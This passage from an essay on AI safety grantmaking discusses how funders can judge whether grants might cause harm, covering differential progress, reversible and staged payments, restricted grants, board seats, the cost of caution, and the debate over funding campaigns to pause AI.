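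But the answer may have nothing to do with harm. DeepMind had no product when most investors refused it, and most of the 21 venture firms that turned down Anthropic reportedly asked what GPT-3 was. Those refusals didn't show whether the companies would make AI more dangerous. Even another safety funder's refusal can be uninformative, because a grantmaker who finds a proposal too weak to fund usually won't work out whether it would also do harm. Refusals can also be mistaken. Linch was investigating minor warning signs about one applicant when another funder made the grant, as far as Linch could tell without the same checks. None of Linch's worries came true.

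The obvious solution is to ask other funders, but this takes time. Chen said Manifund had consulted others on two of its first 20 or so grants, and thought it worth doing for grants above about $50,000. Scott Alexander suggested a private channel for such questions. One reader objected that funders who share opinions privately will stop forming their own, so ten refusals might reflect only one person's judgement. Linch replied that funders should share what a new funder could not easily discover, such as misconduct or a poor unpublished report, and judge public research for themselves.

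### Differential progress

A funder that follows the rule of differential progress supports projects that speed up safety more than capabilities. The ultimate goal is for people to be ready when dangerous AI arrives, but a project that helps one group prepare can leave another less ready.

Suppose that dangerous AI is eight years away, that researchers need ten years to learn how to control it, and that governments need nine years to write and enforce rules for it. A project saves the researchers six months of work and brings the AI forward by one month. The researchers will now be 19 months late instead of 24, and the governments will be 13 months late instead of 12. The project passes the test if the funder counts only technical safety, but the overall effect depends on which delay is more dangerous. RLHF raises the same problem because it made chatbots better behaved but didn't give legislators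 more time.

The rule is most reliable for work that helps everyone prepare and is of little use to AI companies. It is least reliable when the funder specialises in one kind of safety, because the harm from faster AI then falls partly on people whose work the funder doesn't follow.

### Reversible steps and staged payments

When a funder can't tell whether a project will help or harm, it can choose a version that it could stop or undo. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017) compares this to leaving a cloth white, which keeps both colours available because white cloth is easy to dye black but much harder to turn white again. Similarly, a funder can keep a benchmark private for a year and then publish it, but it can't take back a benchmark that AI companies have already copied.

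Keeping a choice open is valuable only if the funder will know more later. The invented grant with a 60 per cent chance of 10 units of good and a 25 per cent chance of 30 units of harm was worth −1.5 units. Suppose a small, harmless pilot would reveal half of the harmful cases in time to cancel the rest of the money. The chance of harm would fall to 12.5 per cent and the expected harm to 3.75 units, so the grant would be worth 2.25. If the pilot revealed nothing, the grant would still be worth −1.5 and the funder would have wasted the time.

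Waiting can also make a grant less valuable. If the delay cut the possible benefit from 10 to 6, the grant would be worth slightly less than nothing even with the useful pilot. MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, gives the example of a chance to influence policy that passes before the funder decides. MichaelA adds that some effects wear off. If a campaign makes politicians notice an issue, they may forget about it once the campaign ends. A new AI company is unlikely to disappear when its first donor loses interest, so funders have more reason to insist on reversibility when considering a grant to start one.

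Paying in instalments protects a funder only if it is willing to withhold the next one. Open Philanthropy spread its OpenAI grant over three years, but a payment schedule doesn't by itself make each payment depend on passing a test. Coefficient now prefers to "bet big from the start" when it is confident in a team. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, is for Resolution, a new organisation that will do alignment research under Geoffrey Irving, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI. A large commitment lets such a group hire people and rent computing power that it couldn't get on short contracts, but gives the funder less chance to react if the research proves more useful for capabilities than for safety.

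### Restrictions, seats and conditions

A funder can restrict a grant to safety work, but the restriction may change very little. Suppose a laboratory already spends $4 million a year on safety, and a foundation gives it $3 million that it may use only for safety. The laboratory can cut its own contribution to $1 million, spend the $3 million saved on capabilities, and still obey the contract. If the foundation gives $6 million, safety spending must rise by at least $2 million, but the laboratory could still move its own $4 million to capabilities.

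The foundation could prevent this by requiring the laboratory to keep spending its own $4 million and by checking its accounts. It could also give the money to a university group that does only safety research, which has no capabilities budget to increase. In that case, general support may be better than a restricted grant, since the researchers probably know more than the funder about what to study next.

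Stein-Perlman thinks funders should sometimes steer a project, either by making their views a condition of the grant or just by stating them, which can work because grantees try to keep funders happy. But steering badly destroys value, and a funder has only limited power over a grantee who doesn't share its aims. Stein-Perlman advises grantmakers to fear any plan that amounts to "empower this sketchy person and hope they do good things".

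A board seat gives a funder more information than a written condition does, and sometimes a vote. But both give the funder less influence once the recipient no longer needs its money, as Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI showed. Before paying for influence, a funder should find out who takes over the seat if its first holder leaves, and what the funder could still withhold if the company became rich. A condition that the company publish test results may last longer than a condition that it be cautious in general, because outsiders can see whether the company has complied.

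### What caution costs

All these precautions can stop good work. Kim wrote in July 2026 that grant evaluations at Coefficient "regularly take months", and a researcher who needs a salary may take another job in that time. Coefficient has since described how it is speeding up. Twelve days after first talking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more than the same amount in two years.

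Stein-Perlman compares the value of finding excellent projects with the value of refusing weak ones. Finding a $1 million project that is ten times as good as the usual grant gains $9 million worth of value. Correctly refusing a $1 million project that is half as good as the usual grant saves only $500,000 worth, one-eighteenth as much. On these figures, a grantmaker should spend far more time searching than screening. However, the calculation assumes that the refused project would still have done some good. Refusing a project that would have done $10 million worth of harm is worth more than finding the excellent one. Stein-Perlman also advises care when a grant could do more damage than wasting the money.

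Caution also gives power to whoever decides what counts as harmful. Stefan Schubert, a commenter on *Issues with centralised grantmaking*, warned that having many separate funders could let more harmful projects through because of the unilateralist's curse. In the argument over Woods's programme, two people replied that others had used this reasoning to concentrate decisions in a small group without a good enough record. One of them named Open Philanthropy, citing its support for OpenAI and close connections to Anthropic. These objections don't refute the mathematics of the curse, but they do suggest that the largest funder should not be the only one with a veto, since a single funder's mistakes are as hard to correct as those of many careless funders.

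Small funders can be useful by supporting projects that larger funders pass over. *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, by someone who gave away money through Manifund, describes the grants as ones that "might have otherwise fallen through gaps". Open Philanthropy had more or less passed on two of the projects. Probably no other funder would step in, so a project the small funder refused would not happen, or would happen much later. That makes an unnecessary refusal a greater loss, but it also makes a harmful grant more clearly the small funder's responsibility.

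### The argument over campaigns to slow AI

One of this funder's grants supported Holly Elmore, who now runs PauseAI US. Funders disagree strongly about whether campaigns like hers are worth the risk of a political backlash.

A participant in the discussion about Woods's programme wanted funders to be wary of campaigns whose demands are vague, impossible to meet or impossible to verify, because they could create opposition that damages "later, better efforts". The participant thought that experts' work on safety standards and on controlling computing power was going well, so there was a lot to lose. Another participant replied that advanced AI might be so close that there would be no later efforts. On that view, funders should lower their standards and worry less about side effects.

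Funders disagree mostly about how well things are going without the campaign, so they can agree completely about the campaign itself and still reach opposite decisions. Suppose a campaign has a 20 per cent chance of raising the odds of a safe outcome by 10 percentage points, and an equal chance of wrecking the experts' quieter work. If that work would have raised the odds by 15 points, the campaign does harm, because it gains an average of 2 points and loses an average of 3. If the work would have added only 3 points, the average loss is 0.6 points, so the campaign is worth funding.

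PauseAI's own appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, argues that a public movement is neglected and could make expert proposals more likely to succeed. If that is right, the campaign and the quieter work help each other, and it is a mistake to treat either as a threat to the other. PauseAI has a reason to take this view because it is asking for money, but a funder could test it by asking legislators' staff whether the protests had made it easier or harder to arrange meetings with policy experts.

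In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore accuses effective altruists of using caution as an excuse, making specific demands for rigour so that they don't have to consider whether a pause is right. She says they stayed away from her protests and then dismissed the idea because the protests were small. Funders make the same mistake if they refuse to fund a campaign and later treat its small size as evidence that it doesn't work. A refusal is also weaker evidence than usual that the campaign is harmful, since the funder may have refused for legal reasons, to protect its reputation, or because its donors own shares in AI companies.

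A staged grant would suit a campaign better than a new AI company. A funder could pay for six months of work on one specific demand, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model, then check polls and politicians' responses before paying for more. The campaign could still tie the issue to one political party within a few weeks, and stopping the campaign may not undo that.
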